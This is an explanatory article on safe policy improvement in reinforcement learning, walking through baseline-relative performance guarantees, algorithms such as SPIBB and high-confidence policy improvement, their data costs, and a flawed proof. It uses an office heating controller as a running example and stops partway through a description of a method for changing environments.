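# Do no-worse-than-baseline guarantees make a learned policy safe?

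## What does a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee promise?

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a branch of reinforcement learning that studies how to replace a decision rule already in use. An SPI method learns a new rule from data recorded under the old one. It guarantees that, with high probability, the new rule will earn on average at least as much reward as the old one, or fall short by no more than a stated amount. Researchers in the field call a rule that meets this guarantee "safe". *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) points out that most existing guarantees concern learning from stored data in "tabular" problems, where the possible situations and actions are few enough to list in a table.

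### The setting

Suppose a program controls the heating in an office building. Every 15 minutes it reads the room temperatures, the outdoor temperature and the time, then sets the boiler to low, medium or high. It has run for one winter and kept a log. The owner suspects a better controller exists and wants to learn one from the log, without experimenting on the people who work there.

*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary in full. Here, the *state* is the readings at one moment, and the *action* is the boiler setting. Each action is followed by a *reward*, a number that scores how well things are going, such as one point if every occupied room is warm enough, minus a small penalty for gas use. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. On a mild morning, for example, the old controller might choose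 low nine times in ten and medium otherwise.

One run of the task is a day, counted from six in the morning, which makes 96 decisions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run, with later rewards usually worth less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point earned in the last quarter-hour of the day counts about 38 percent as much as a point earned in the first. The return varies from day to day because the weather changes, people come and go, and the policy makes some choices at random. The *expected return* of a policy π, written ρ(π), is its average return over all possible runs.

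A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the mathematical model behind these terms. It consists of the possible states and actions, the rewards, the discount factor, the probability of starting in each state, and the probability of moving from any state to any other after a given action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the building reached the present state. Nobody knows a real building's true transition probabilities, but the log contains transitions sampled from them.

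Reinforcement learning usually finds a good policy by trial and error, and Simão notes that this can take millions of trials. That is tolerable in a simulator, but in the building it would often leave offices cold. *Offline* or *batch* learning avoids the problem by using a fixed dataset, without interacting with the environment again until someone installs the resulting policy. The policy that produced the data is the *behavior policy*. The *baseline* is the policy now in use, against which the owner will compare any new one. In the heating example, as in most of the literature, the behavior policy and the baseline are the same.

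### The guarantee

A recent formal statement comes from Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. With π for the new policy and π₀ for the baseline, and with both returns taken in the true environment, it reads:

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inequality inside the brackets compares two averages. Suppose the old controller has an expected return of 40 and the slack ζ is 1. The new controller then counts as no worse if its expected return is at least 39, the certified floor. The slack is in units of reward, so judging its size requires knowing how the reward works. Here, a shortfall of 1 is roughly one more cold quarter-hour each morning, on average.

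Galesloot and colleagues call ζ a slack parameter and add that improvement does not necessarily follow. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses a more direct name, "admissible performance loss". In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016), however, ζ is a margin of improvement that the method tries to maximize, and a safe policy is one whose true performance is no worse than the baseline's. Readers comparing these papers therefore have to check whether ζ means an allowed loss or an improvement over the baseline.

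The user does not always choose the slack, ζ. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a well-known SPI algorithm in which the user sets δ and the minimum number of times an action must appear in the data. A formula then determines ζ.

Despite its name, the "safe policy improvement" inequality limits losses but doesn't require any improvement. Simão observes that an algorithm that always returns the behavior policy meets the criterion. Returning the baseline is what a cautious method should do when the log has too little data to support a change. Any gains depend on the method's search for a better policy.

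### Where the probability lies

The failure probability δ is the maximum allowed chance, taken over possible datasets, that the method returns a policy below the floor. The log came from one winter. Different weather, visitors or random choices by the old controller would have produced a different log, from which the method might have returned a different policy. With δ = 0.05, at most one in twenty of these possible logs would lead the method to return a policy below the floor.

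Researchers check their methods by simulating this process. Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset, trained a policy on it and computed how well the policy performed, and they repeated this 100,000 times. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported both the overall average and the average of the ten worst runs. Those runs had the unluckiest datasets, and each was scored by the expected return ρ of the resulting policy. Because ρ already averages over luck within a single day before δ enters the calculation, the ten worst runs do not represent the ten worst days in the building.

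The failure probability also measures bad replacements as a share of all datasets, not as a share of the replacements. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 possible winters, the method finds too little evidence and returns the old controller. In the other 100 it proposes a new one, and 50 of those fall below the floor. The method has failed in 5 percent of winters, so it satisfies the guarantee at δ = 0.05, yet half of its proposals were bad. This is an extreme case, and the methods in the literature often fail much less than their δ permits. But the owner cannot judge from δ alone how far to trust a proposal, because that also depends on how often the method makes one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both a mistake rate (how often the method returns a policy worse than the baseline) and an improvement rate (how often it returns a strictly better one). In more than 2,000 repetitions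 on synthetic data, the method kept its mistake rate at or below 0.05.

Laroche and colleagues start from another reading of the probability, a Bayesian one that holds the dataset fixed and treats the environment as unknown. Many different buildings could have produced this log, some more plausibly than others, and the new policy must reach the performance floor in enough of them to make up at least 1 − δ of the total plausibility. They contrast this with the frequentist bounds of older work, which hold the building fixed and vary the winter. The Bayesian reading is closer to the owner's question, which is about the log in hand, but it requires a judgment of how plausible each building was before anyone saw the data. Neither reading guarantees the result on a particular day, which also depends on chance.

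### A floor that the user picks

The older line includes the definition that did most to fix the word "safe" in this sense. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user pick two numbers, a performance floor ρ− and a failure probability δ. An algorithm is safe, on their definition, if

Pr( the algorithm proposes a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ− ) ≤ δ

They let the algorithm assume only that the environment is a Markov decision process, or a version of one in which the controller cannot observe the full state. They also require the guarantee to hold however anyone tunes the algorithm's remaining settings. When no candidate policy passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in use.

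The definition uses a number as the floor, which the user can set anywhere, and doesn't refer to a baseline policy. If the old controller earns 40, then setting ρ− = 40 gives exactly the no-worse-than-baseline promise. With ρ− = 30, a controller clearly worse than the old one can count as safe. With ρ− = 50, the old controller falls short, and the algorithm may propose only policies it can certify as large improvements. Thomas and colleagues set ρ− to an estimate of the initial policy's performance in all their experiments. They recommend this choice for persuading a user to let an algorithm tune a previously fixed policy, since it gives high confidence that performance will not drop. They also mention that the user could move the floor as better policies are found. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) likewise allows ρ− to be the performance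 of the initial policy or the previous one.

The two forms of the guarantee coincide when ρ− equals ρ(π₀) − ζ, but in practice they require different knowledge. Laroche and colleagues note that their own method needs access to the baseline policy, while others need to know how well the baseline performs. That performance figure is usually an estimate. If the old controller's estimated return is 38 because of a hard winter, but its true expected return is 40, a floor set from that estimate guarantees the owner only 38.

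Thomas and colleagues apply the word "safe" to policies as well as to algorithms. A policy is safe if one can ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that its expected return is at least ρ−. They caution that calling a policy safe is "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data", not about the policy itself. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) repeat the remark in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, their account of recommendation systems built at Adobe.

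The caution deserves more attention than its place in a definitions section suggests. In ordinary engineering, safety is a property of the device itself. A relief valve opens at its set pressure whether or not anyone has gathered statistics on it. In Thomas and colleagues' sense, a policy can be safe given one log but not another, even though it would take the same actions in either case. Even "belief" slightly overstates what a frequentist guarantee provides, because the 5 percent describes how the method performs across many logs. The owner has only one log, which may be misleading without containing any sign of it.

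### Why researchers call it safety

The word "safe" came from a practical obstacle. Thomas and colleagues wrote that most reinforcement learning algorithms offer no assurance that they will work, which keeps them out of applications where a bad policy could be costly or even dangerous. They cite a study of marketing policy for the first case and a trial of automated anesthesia for the second. Petrik and colleagues similarly write that managers responsible for a product, a hospital or an investment do not usually deploy an untested policy without some assurance of how it compares with the current one.

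Testing a new policy in a trial run is often impractical, for two reasons that Laroche and colleagues give. Many learned policies run on large numbers of separate devices that companies cannot patch quickly, and in fields such as crop management and clinical testing, a decision's outcome may take several years to show. A bad update could stay in effect for a long time, lose users' trust and do irreversible damage. When the first deployment is also the first test, a guarantee computed from old data is very useful, and "safety" is a reasonable name for what the manager wants from it.

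But the guarantee protects only what the reward measures. In Theocharous and colleagues' recommendation systems, the reward is 1 when a user accepts a recommendation and 0 otherwise. They use "safe deployment" to mean putting a new policy into service without disruption from the previous one. Their example of the rule is never to deploy a policy that brings in fewer total clicks per user, although a drop in clicks would harm no one.

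A more familiar meaning of safety in reinforcement learning is avoiding states and actions that can cause catastrophic failure in critical applications. Cohen and colleagues cite a group of studies on safe exploration with this aim, and distinguish it from their own notion, which applies to policies rather than to states and actions. They call a policy safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline. In the heating example, safety in the first sense would mean keeping boiler pressure below some limit, whatever the comfort or the gas bill. To judge safety in Cohen and colleagues' sense, we would compare the policy's average return with the baseline's.

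A controller can stay within a safety limit or do no worse than the baseline without doing both. A controller that leaves the boiler off all winter never exceeds the pressure limit, but it performs far worse than the baseline. A controller that exceeds the limit exactly as often as the baseline does, and is otherwise slightly more economical, still satisfies the no-worse-than-baseline guarantee.

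Specialists know that they use the word "safety" for both. Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term" and list four senses, including the ability to interrupt a system and exploration in hazardous surroundings. They use the sense that concerns uncertainty about the environment's parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) includes the two main meanings in its definition of the field, which covers problems in which it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints. Simão treats them as separate problems in separate chapters. He points out that an autonomous car whose only objective is a short journey might drive dangerously fast, and he argues that a separate safety signal is more practical than a reward that has to account for everything.

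Galesloot and colleagues reserve the term "safety guarantee" for a bound on the probability of reaching states that someone has marked as unsafe. They say SPI provides a performance guarantee instead, because it assumes the baseline is safe and doesn't bound how safe the resulting policy is. They build SPI methods themselves, so this distinction is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the field.

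If the building's owner is told that the new controller is safe with 95 percent confidence, they will probably think of burst pipes and an overheated boiler before average daily returns. How much of this ordinary meaning of "safe" does a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee capture?

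## How do algorithms earn the guarantee, and how much data does it take?

Whether a learned policy is safe depends partly on how strong the guarantee is numerically, which depends on how the method arrives at it. Every method has to evaluate the new policy using data logged under the old one. High-confidence policy improvement tests a single candidate policy on held-out data. Baseline bootstrapping lets the new policy differ from the old one only where the log contains plenty of data, and it has no final test.

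### Testing one candidate on held-out data

An algorithm that searches for a good policy and checks it on the same log is likely to overestimate how good that policy is. Suppose it tests two policies, and each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a bad one. The probability that at least one test passes a bad policy can then reach 10 percent. A real search covers far more policies, and the highest score is often partly due to luck.

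Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the log before the search begins. A fifth of the recorded runs become the training set, and the rest become the test set. The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. It searches the training set for one candidate, the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test. If it expects none to pass, it takes the one that it predicts will come closest.
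2. It uses the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
3. If the bound reaches the floor ρ−, it returns the candidate, and otherwise "No Solution Found".

Because the test set serves for one test of one policy, the failure probability stays at δ however many policies the search went through.

Step 2 has to estimate the return of a policy that made none of the decisions in the log. It does so by *importance weighting*, which multiplies the return of each recorded run by a weight:

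w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / π₀(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)]

Each fraction is the candidate π's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the baseline π₀'s. If the old controller chooses medium one time in ten on a mild morning and the candidate would choose it half the time, a recorded choice of medium contributes a factor of 5. A recorded choice of low contributes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Runs that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline therefore count for more. The weighted returns, averaged over all possible logs, equal the candidate's expected return. If the candidate uses actions that the baseline never takes, the estimate is too low, which errs on the side of caution.

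The weights vary widely when runs are long. The heating controller makes 96 decisions a day. If the candidate is 10 percent more likely than the baseline to take each recorded action, that day's weight is 1.1⁹⁶, or about 9,400. If it is 10 percent less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00004. A few days can then dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that such methods need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

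The lower bound has to allow for such swings. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, cap every weighted return at some number c, and compute

lower bound = mean − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where n is the number of test runs, and the mean and the variance s² are those of the capped values. Capping can only lower the mean, since no weighted return is negative, so the bound remains valid. A small c shrinks the last term but discards more of the large values, and the algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the test data to choose a good compromise.

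This bound assumes nothing about how the weighted returns are distributed. Thomas and colleagues also try tighter bounds from Student's t-test, which treats the mean as normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to see how much the mean varies. They call algorithms that use either of these "semi-safe" because both can fail more often than δ allows. In 100,000 simulated trials with heavy-tailed data and δ = 0.05, the first bound never failed, while the bootstrap failed about 5 percent of the time, as intended.

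They tested the algorithm on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They set δ to 0.05 and tried logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 runs. With 50 runs, the assumption-free bound never permitted a change, because at about 40 test runs the last term of the formula alone subtracts more than 0.2 from a return that cannot exceed 1. With 900 runs the algorithm could certify an improvement, and with 5,000 all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

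A variant that mixes the candidate policy with the baseline needed only 400 runs. It sets the proportions by cross-validation (repeated trial splits of the training set). Staying near the baseline keeps the search from fitting chance patterns in a small training set.

Thomas and colleagues also ran an incremental version, which deploys each policy it certifies, collects more runs and repeats the process. With the bootstrap, it certified improvements after as few as 50 runs. In Mountain Car, fewer than 0.6 percent of the policies it declared safe were below the floor; the limit was 5 percent. They saw no failures in a small grid problem or in a marketing problem based on a large company's data, though they ran the marketing experiment only ten times.

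These amounts of data are manageable, at least where runs are short and cheap. In the heating example, a run lasts a day, so 900 runs would take five 180-day winters.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Baseline bootstrapping first estimates a model of the environment from the log. For each state and action, it counts how often each next state followed and uses those frequencies as transition probabilities. Ordinary batch learning would then return the best policy for this estimated model.

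Laroche and colleagues show how that goes wrong in a 25-square maze where the agent moves in the intended direction only 75 percent of the time. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even large logs contained them only once or twice. If one of those attempts turned out well by chance, the estimated model greatly overestimated the action's value, and ordinary learning built a policy around that action, sometimes a disastrous one.

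SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) sets a threshold, N∧. If a state-action pair occurs fewer than N∧ times in the log, the new policy must take that action in that state with exactly the baseline's probability. SPIBB gives the state's remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. It then recalculates the values under the revised policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

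Suppose the log contains 400 visits to a certain cold-morning state, where the old controller chose low 40 times, medium 240 times and high 120 times, matching its probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 percent. With N∧ = 100, low has too few samples, so it keeps its 10 percent. If the model rates medium above high, the new controller chooses medium 90 percent of the time and never chooses high. With N∧ = 200, only medium has enough samples, so no probability can shift between actions and the new controller behaves in this state exactly as the old one did. SPIBB thus falls back on the baseline state by state, whereas high-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a whole policy.

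SPIBB grew out of the robust approach of Petrik and colleagues, which considers every environment reasonably consistent with the log and looks for the policy with the greatest advantage over the baseline in the worst of those environments. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and proposed an approximation. Laroche and colleagues report that the safety test this approximation needs failed every time in their experiments. SPIBB searches only among policies whose possible loss it can bound, rather than trying to find the policy with the best worst case.

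The bound on the loss is

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − (estimated gain)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible absolute value of an expected return. The square root limits the error in the estimated transition probabilities of a well-covered pair. The factor in front of it converts that error into lost return. It contains 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting, because a small error at each step can add up over those steps. The estimated gain is the new policy's expected return minus the baseline's, both computed in the model.

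Nobody knows the gain in advance. Leaving it out and solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = [32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

Halving the slack therefore requires four times as many observations of every pair the method changes. If V_max stays fixed, raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 requires 25 times as many observations.

### What a useful floor costs

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula to a small problem called Wet Chicken. A person in a boat earns more reward the closer they get to a waterfall, but going over it sends them back to the start. The river has 25 positions, and the person can paddle or drift in 5 ways. The discount factor is 0.95, and returns lie between 0 and 80.

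Scholl and colleagues calculated that N∧ must be 1,832,114 for a slack of 8 and a failure probability of 0.05. (The formula gives about 2.07 million with their rounded V_max of 20.) They judged that SPIBB would return the baseline unless the log held far more than 10 million observations, and left it out of the experiment.

Their baseline makes the problem worse. It heads for the middle of the river and tries to stay there, but one time in five it picks an action at random, so each action other than its preferred one has a probability of 4 percent. SPIBB can't change the policy in a state until at least two actions there have passed the threshold. With a probability of 4 percent, the second action needs about 46 million visits to that state to pass. At the heating controller's 96 decisions a day, this would take about 1,300 years.

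Even with all this data, the guaranteed return would be low. The baseline's expected return is 29.5, so a slack of 8 allows a new policy's expected return to be as low as 21.5. Choosing actions uniformly at random earns 20.7, and the best possible policy earns 43.1. A new policy could therefore lose about nine-tenths of the baseline's advantage over random actions and still count as no worse than the baseline.

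Scholl and colleagues did test a softer variant of SPIBB, called Soft-SPIBB, on the same problem. It replaces the threshold with a budget, ε, for each state. Moving probability to or from an action uses more of the budget if the log contains few examples of that action. The original safety proof contains an error, so Scholl and colleagues added the condition that, according to the returns in the log, the new policy's choices in each state must be at least as good on average as the baseline's. The repaired method has a slack of εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max limits the size of any return. With ε = 0.01 and G_max = 40, the slack is again 8.

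This method's slack does not depend on the data. A larger log only lets the policy change more within the same budget. At a failure probability of 1 percent, if two actions in a state have 10,000 observations each, the method can move about 11 percentage points of probability from one to the other.

The experiment compared two versions of the repaired method. One measures uncertainty with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of observations. The other uses an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which also accounts for how much the observed returns vary. A third method, DUIPI, estimates the variance of each action's value and lowers the values that are uncertain. Each return below is the average over the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs.

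| Steps in the log | Soft method, Hoeffding: return | Soft method, Maurer–Pontil: return | Soft method: certified floor | DUIPI: return | DUIPI: estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
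| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Scholl and colleagues chose settings under which the floors should hold in at least 99 percent of runs, and the floors held in every run. The researchers take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose, and the gap between the floors and the returns also suggests this. Even the unluckiest runs of the soft method always averaged at least the baseline's 29.5. But with up to 10,000 steps, all three methods barely improved on the baseline.

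A tighter floor reduces performance. When Scholl and colleagues halved ε, the certified floor rose to 25.5, but with a million steps the worst-case return of the Hoeffding version fell from 32.1 to 30.9.

DUIPI has by far the most useful floor. The floor equals the baseline's return at 100,000 steps and is well above it at 500,000. But the method treats action values as normally distributed, ignores correlations between them and approximates how errors spread from one to another. Its floor is therefore an estimate, which held up in this problem, but the same approximations may not be good enough in others.

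### Small thresholds with good results

Researchers rarely use the thresholds that the theory requires. In a separate experiment on Wet Chicken, Scholl and colleagues tuned each method for performance and chose N∧ = 7 for SPIBB. The formula then gives a slack of about 4,350, before any credit for estimated gain, in a problem where no return exceeds 80. The guaranteed floor stays below zero, the worst possible return, until N∧ reaches roughly 150,000. For the repaired soft method, they chose δ = 1, which allows the guarantee to fail every time.

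High-confidence policy improvement gets similar treatment. When Laroche and colleagues included it in their comparison, the setting that performed best was δ = 0.9.

With these settings the guarantees are empty, but the methods do well. In the 25-square maze, Laroche and colleagues tried thresholds from 5 to 100. Averaged over the worst 1 percent of runs, SPIBB did at least as well as the baseline, except for slight losses when a low threshold was combined with a log of only ten runs. They also generated random environments with 50 states and gave each a near-optimal baseline, so that a careless change would probably do damage. With N∧ = 10, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe by the same measure.

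A further experiment used a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. A neural network replaced the table, and a measure of similarity between states replaced the exact counts. The guarantee does not cover this case. Trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, an ordinary deep learning method did significantly worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10 percent of runs. SPIBB beat the baseline on average, and with thresholds of 8 or more it also beat it in its worst 10 percent of runs.

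Leaving rarely tried actions alone evidently prevents a common and serious kind of error, and it does so with far less data than the proof requires. The test problems are much easier than the case the proof has to cover, which is the least favorable environment consistent with the log, where errors in every transition combine to mislead the method.

Some methods without a guarantee performed better than those with one. Laroche and colleagues tried a variant of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. They could not prove it safe, but it performed better than the original in most of their tests and was often safer. In Scholl and colleagues' comparison, another unproven variant performed best of the SPIBB family on Wet Chicken.

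This track record is good evidence for the methods, but it doesn't give the building's owner a certificate. Researchers could use a simulator to count the failures, and Scholl and colleagues could also use one to choose the threshold. The owner has one log and can't find out whether 7 is a suitable threshold for this building without installing the new controller.

### Tighter bounds

Part of the data requirement comes from how the guarantee is proved, and a better proof can reduce that part. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) starts with the term 2^|S| in the SPIBB formula, which is there because an action might lead to any combination of states and the error bound has to cover them all. Because the term is inside a logarithm, it makes the required number of observations grow roughly in proportion to the number of states.

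Wienhöft and colleagues remove it by rewriting the environment so that every action has at most two possible outcomes. If an action can lead to states A, B or C, they treat it as a draw between A and "not A", followed if necessary by a draw between B and C. This preserves the probability of ending up in each state and the return of every policy. The rewriting is only in the proof, so users can run SPIBB unchanged and claim the better guarantee. The required number of observations now grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

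The saving is large for problems with many states. With 10,000 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term falls from about 6,950 to 27. For Wet Chicken it falls from 25.8 to 14.7, which reduces the requirement from 2.07 million observations per pair to about 1.18 million. Wienhöft and colleagues derived a second bound that replaces the usual inequality with a more exact calculation from the beta distribution. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes this bound as the best known. It reduces the Wet Chicken requirement to roughly 870,000 observations per pair.

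Most of the remaining data requirement comes from the other factor in the formula, 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²), which is 80,000 for Wet Chicken with a slack of 8. Even if the logarithmic term shrank to 1, the formula would still require 80,000 observations per pair. Any large further saving must come from a better analysis of how model errors reduce return, or from prior knowledge of the environment.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses the fact that engineers often know which state-action pairs share the same probabilities, even when they don't know the probabilities themselves. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may be equally likely to slip wherever it stands. The method pools the observations from all such pairs, so each pair reaches the required number of observations sooner. The guarantee still holds because the pooled observations are repetitions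 of the same experiment. The method also discards actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy whatever the probabilities are. Together these steps cut the data requirement by several orders of magnitude in tests, but they depend on the engineer being right about which probabilities are equal.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Policy Learning with Abstention* combines a held-out test with a local fallback. It deals with one-step decisions between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. The algorithm uses the training data to find the policies that perform almost as well as the best one, then identifies the patients they disagree about. It abstains for some or all of these patients and leaves the decision to the baseline. The lower confidence bound on the combined policy's improvement over the baseline must then be positive on the held-out test data.

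The algorithm repeats this with up to five settings that make abstaining more or less likely, and it returns the first policy that passes. To keep the overall failure probability at 0.05, it runs each test at the 0.01 level. On synthetic data with about 1,000 samples or more, it improved on the baseline more often, and by a larger margin, than the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues. With 500 samples or fewer, a simpler method that never abstains did better. Such small samples can suffice because each patient involves a single decision, so the importance weights never multiply. The test also relies on a normal approximation, which makes the method semi-safe in the 2015 terminology.

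*Deep SPI*, by Delgrange and colleagues, extends the idea to large problems in which the policy keeps collecting data as it learns. It trains a neural network to predict rewards and next states, and uses the network as a model of the environment. If the new policy stays close to the old one, its true improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus a margin that shrinks as the model's average prediction error falls. This removes the need to count visits to every state, which is infeasible when the states are screen images.

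The conditions are strict, however. With γ = 0.99, the theorem lets an update raise the probability of any action by no more than about 1 percent of its current value. The slack is also a large multiple of the prediction error. For example, suppose a task's runs average 1,000 steps, rewards are at most 1 per step, and an update goes half as far as the theorem allows. If the model predicts next states perfectly and misjudges rewards by only 0.001 on average, the slack is about 300, even though the discounted return cannot exceed 100.

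The practical algorithm uses a mechanism from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, that removes the incentive to exceed the limit on updates but does not enforce that limit. Across 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or exceeded PPO's overall performance. That is a good result for an algorithm derived from safety theory, but game scores cannot show whether each update kept performance above a useful floor.

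In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) aim for the best average result and do not guarantee a minimum. Their update raises the probability of actions that appear better than the policy's average and lowers the others, with smaller adjustments where the estimates are noisier. If the estimates were exact, every update would improve the policy. They prove that with noisy estimates the policy approaches the best one as the noise shrinks to zero, but they give no high-probability guarantee for a finite amount of data. The update improved several existing algorithms, including one that learns from stored data, and added about 108 Elo points to a strong program for Go on a small board.

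In one experiment, Oren and colleagues found no benefit from choosing actions by a lower confidence bound, the kind of caution SPI methods rely on. But on Wet Chicken, several cautious methods beat ordinary learning even on average. A likely reason for the difference is that Oren and colleagues added fresh noise at each round of learning, so an action overrated in one round could lose its advantage in the next, whereas a fixed log repeats the same misleading observations in every round.

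## When does the guarantee fail on its own terms?

The failure probability δ covers only the chance that the log happens to be misleading, not a mistake in the proof, a building that has changed since the controller recorded the log, or a faulty thermometer. It also applies to a single update, and a controller in long use may get many. In each of these cases, the expected return can fall below the certified floor more often than δ allows.

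### A proof with a false assumption

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) introduced Soft-SPIBB, which replaces SPIBB's threshold with a budget, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. They described it as "provably-safe" and supported this with two theorems. The first covers only policies whose choices in every state are at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the estimated model. Nadjahi and colleagues thought this condition too conservative, and their algorithms are guaranteed to meet it only if stopped after one round of improvement. The safety of the full method therefore depended on the second theorem, which replaces the condition with an assumption about uncertainty.

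Each state-action pair has an error bound proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the pair occurs in the log. The theorem assumes that, after any action, the average error bound at the next step is at most κ times the current one, for some constant κ below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. The proof adds up errors along a run. At each step, the error bound can grow by a factor of κ, while discounting shrinks its contribution by a factor of γ. If κγ is less than 1, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. Otherwise they may never shrink, and the proof gives no bound.

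Scholl and colleagues refuted the assumption with a very small environment. It has a start state with one action, which leads with equal probability to any of n end states. Suppose n is 2 and the log contains 100 runs, so the start state has 100 observations. If the runs divide evenly, each end state has 50 observations, and its error bound is √(100/50), or 1.41, times the bound at the start. If the runs divide 90 to 10, the average factor is 2.1. In general the average factor is at least √n, and a larger log does not help because the additional runs also divide among the end states.

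The assumption requires a factor below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 1.41 at γ = 0.707 and 1.05 at γ = 0.95. An example with two end states therefore violates the assumption whenever γ is above about 0.707. For smaller γ, the example needs more end states.

Many ordinary environments have a similar structure, which may require only that one action lead to many situations the policy can't reach any other way. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used as a benchmark, where every action has four possible next states. They found no baseline and dataset for which the assumption held throughout when the discount factor was above 0.6, and the benchmark uses 0.95.

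The counterexample shows that the proof fails, but not that the algorithm returns bad policies, because with only one action no policy can be worse than the baseline. In Scholl and colleagues' experiments, the original Soft-SPIBB did slightly better than their repaired version, including in the worst 1 percent of runs. Still, anyone who chose the method for its guarantee didn't have one, and they could not have used their log to detect this, because the assumption involves the environment's true transition probabilities. Other researchers relied on the claim. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) presents the bound as established, and Scholl and colleagues also found the claim in a 2020 thesis on autonomous driving.

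The repair goes back to the first theorem, which also needed correcting. Nadjahi and colleagues had applied Hoeffding's inequality, a result about sums of independent observations, to action values computed from the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues knew of no way to justify that step, so they instead estimated the value of each state-action pair by averaging the returns that followed it in the log.

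The proof then divides the difference in value between the new policy and the baseline into two parts. The first is the change estimated from average logged returns, which cannot be negative because the repaired algorithm allows only changes that look at least as good as the baseline by that estimate. The second comes from errors in those averages. The budget ε limits it to εG_max per step, which adds up over a discounted run to the method's slack of εG_max/(1 − γ).

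Even the repaired theorem requires the returns in each average to be independent, which is easy to overlook. If the heating controller visits the same cold-morning state at 7:00 and again at 7:30, both returns include nearly all the same rewards from the rest of the day. Counting only the first visit each day is one way to meet this condition, but it would reduce an already small number of observations.

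### An environment that changes

Every method so far uses past data to predict future returns. Thomas and colleagues note that this requires the environment to stay the same, and that their guarantees are only approximate if it doesn't. They add that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day to keep up with changes. They suspect that the error from a changing environment could matter more than the error from the normal approximation, which makes some of their tests only "semi-safe".

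Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, measured the damage and proposed a remedy for gradual change. Their guarantee requires that, with probability of at least, say, 95 percent, the new policy's expected return in a particular future run be no lower than the baseline's.

No amount of data can support the guarantee if the environment may change arbitrarily. A common restriction is to limit how much the transition probabilities and rewards can change between consecutive runs, but Chandak and colleagues show that a policy's expected return can still change a lot. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, no reward is larger than 1, and the probabilities after each action change by a total of only 0.001 between runs. Their formula then allows the expected return to change by 9.9, out of a maximum of 100. They also constructed an environment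 in which the change is as large as the formula allows.

They therefore assume something stronger, that each policy's expected return follows a smooth curve over time. Their method, SPIN, works in four steps:

1. It uses importance weighting to estimate what the candidate and the baseline would each have earned in every past run.
2. It fits a curve to each policy's estimates and extends it to the future run.
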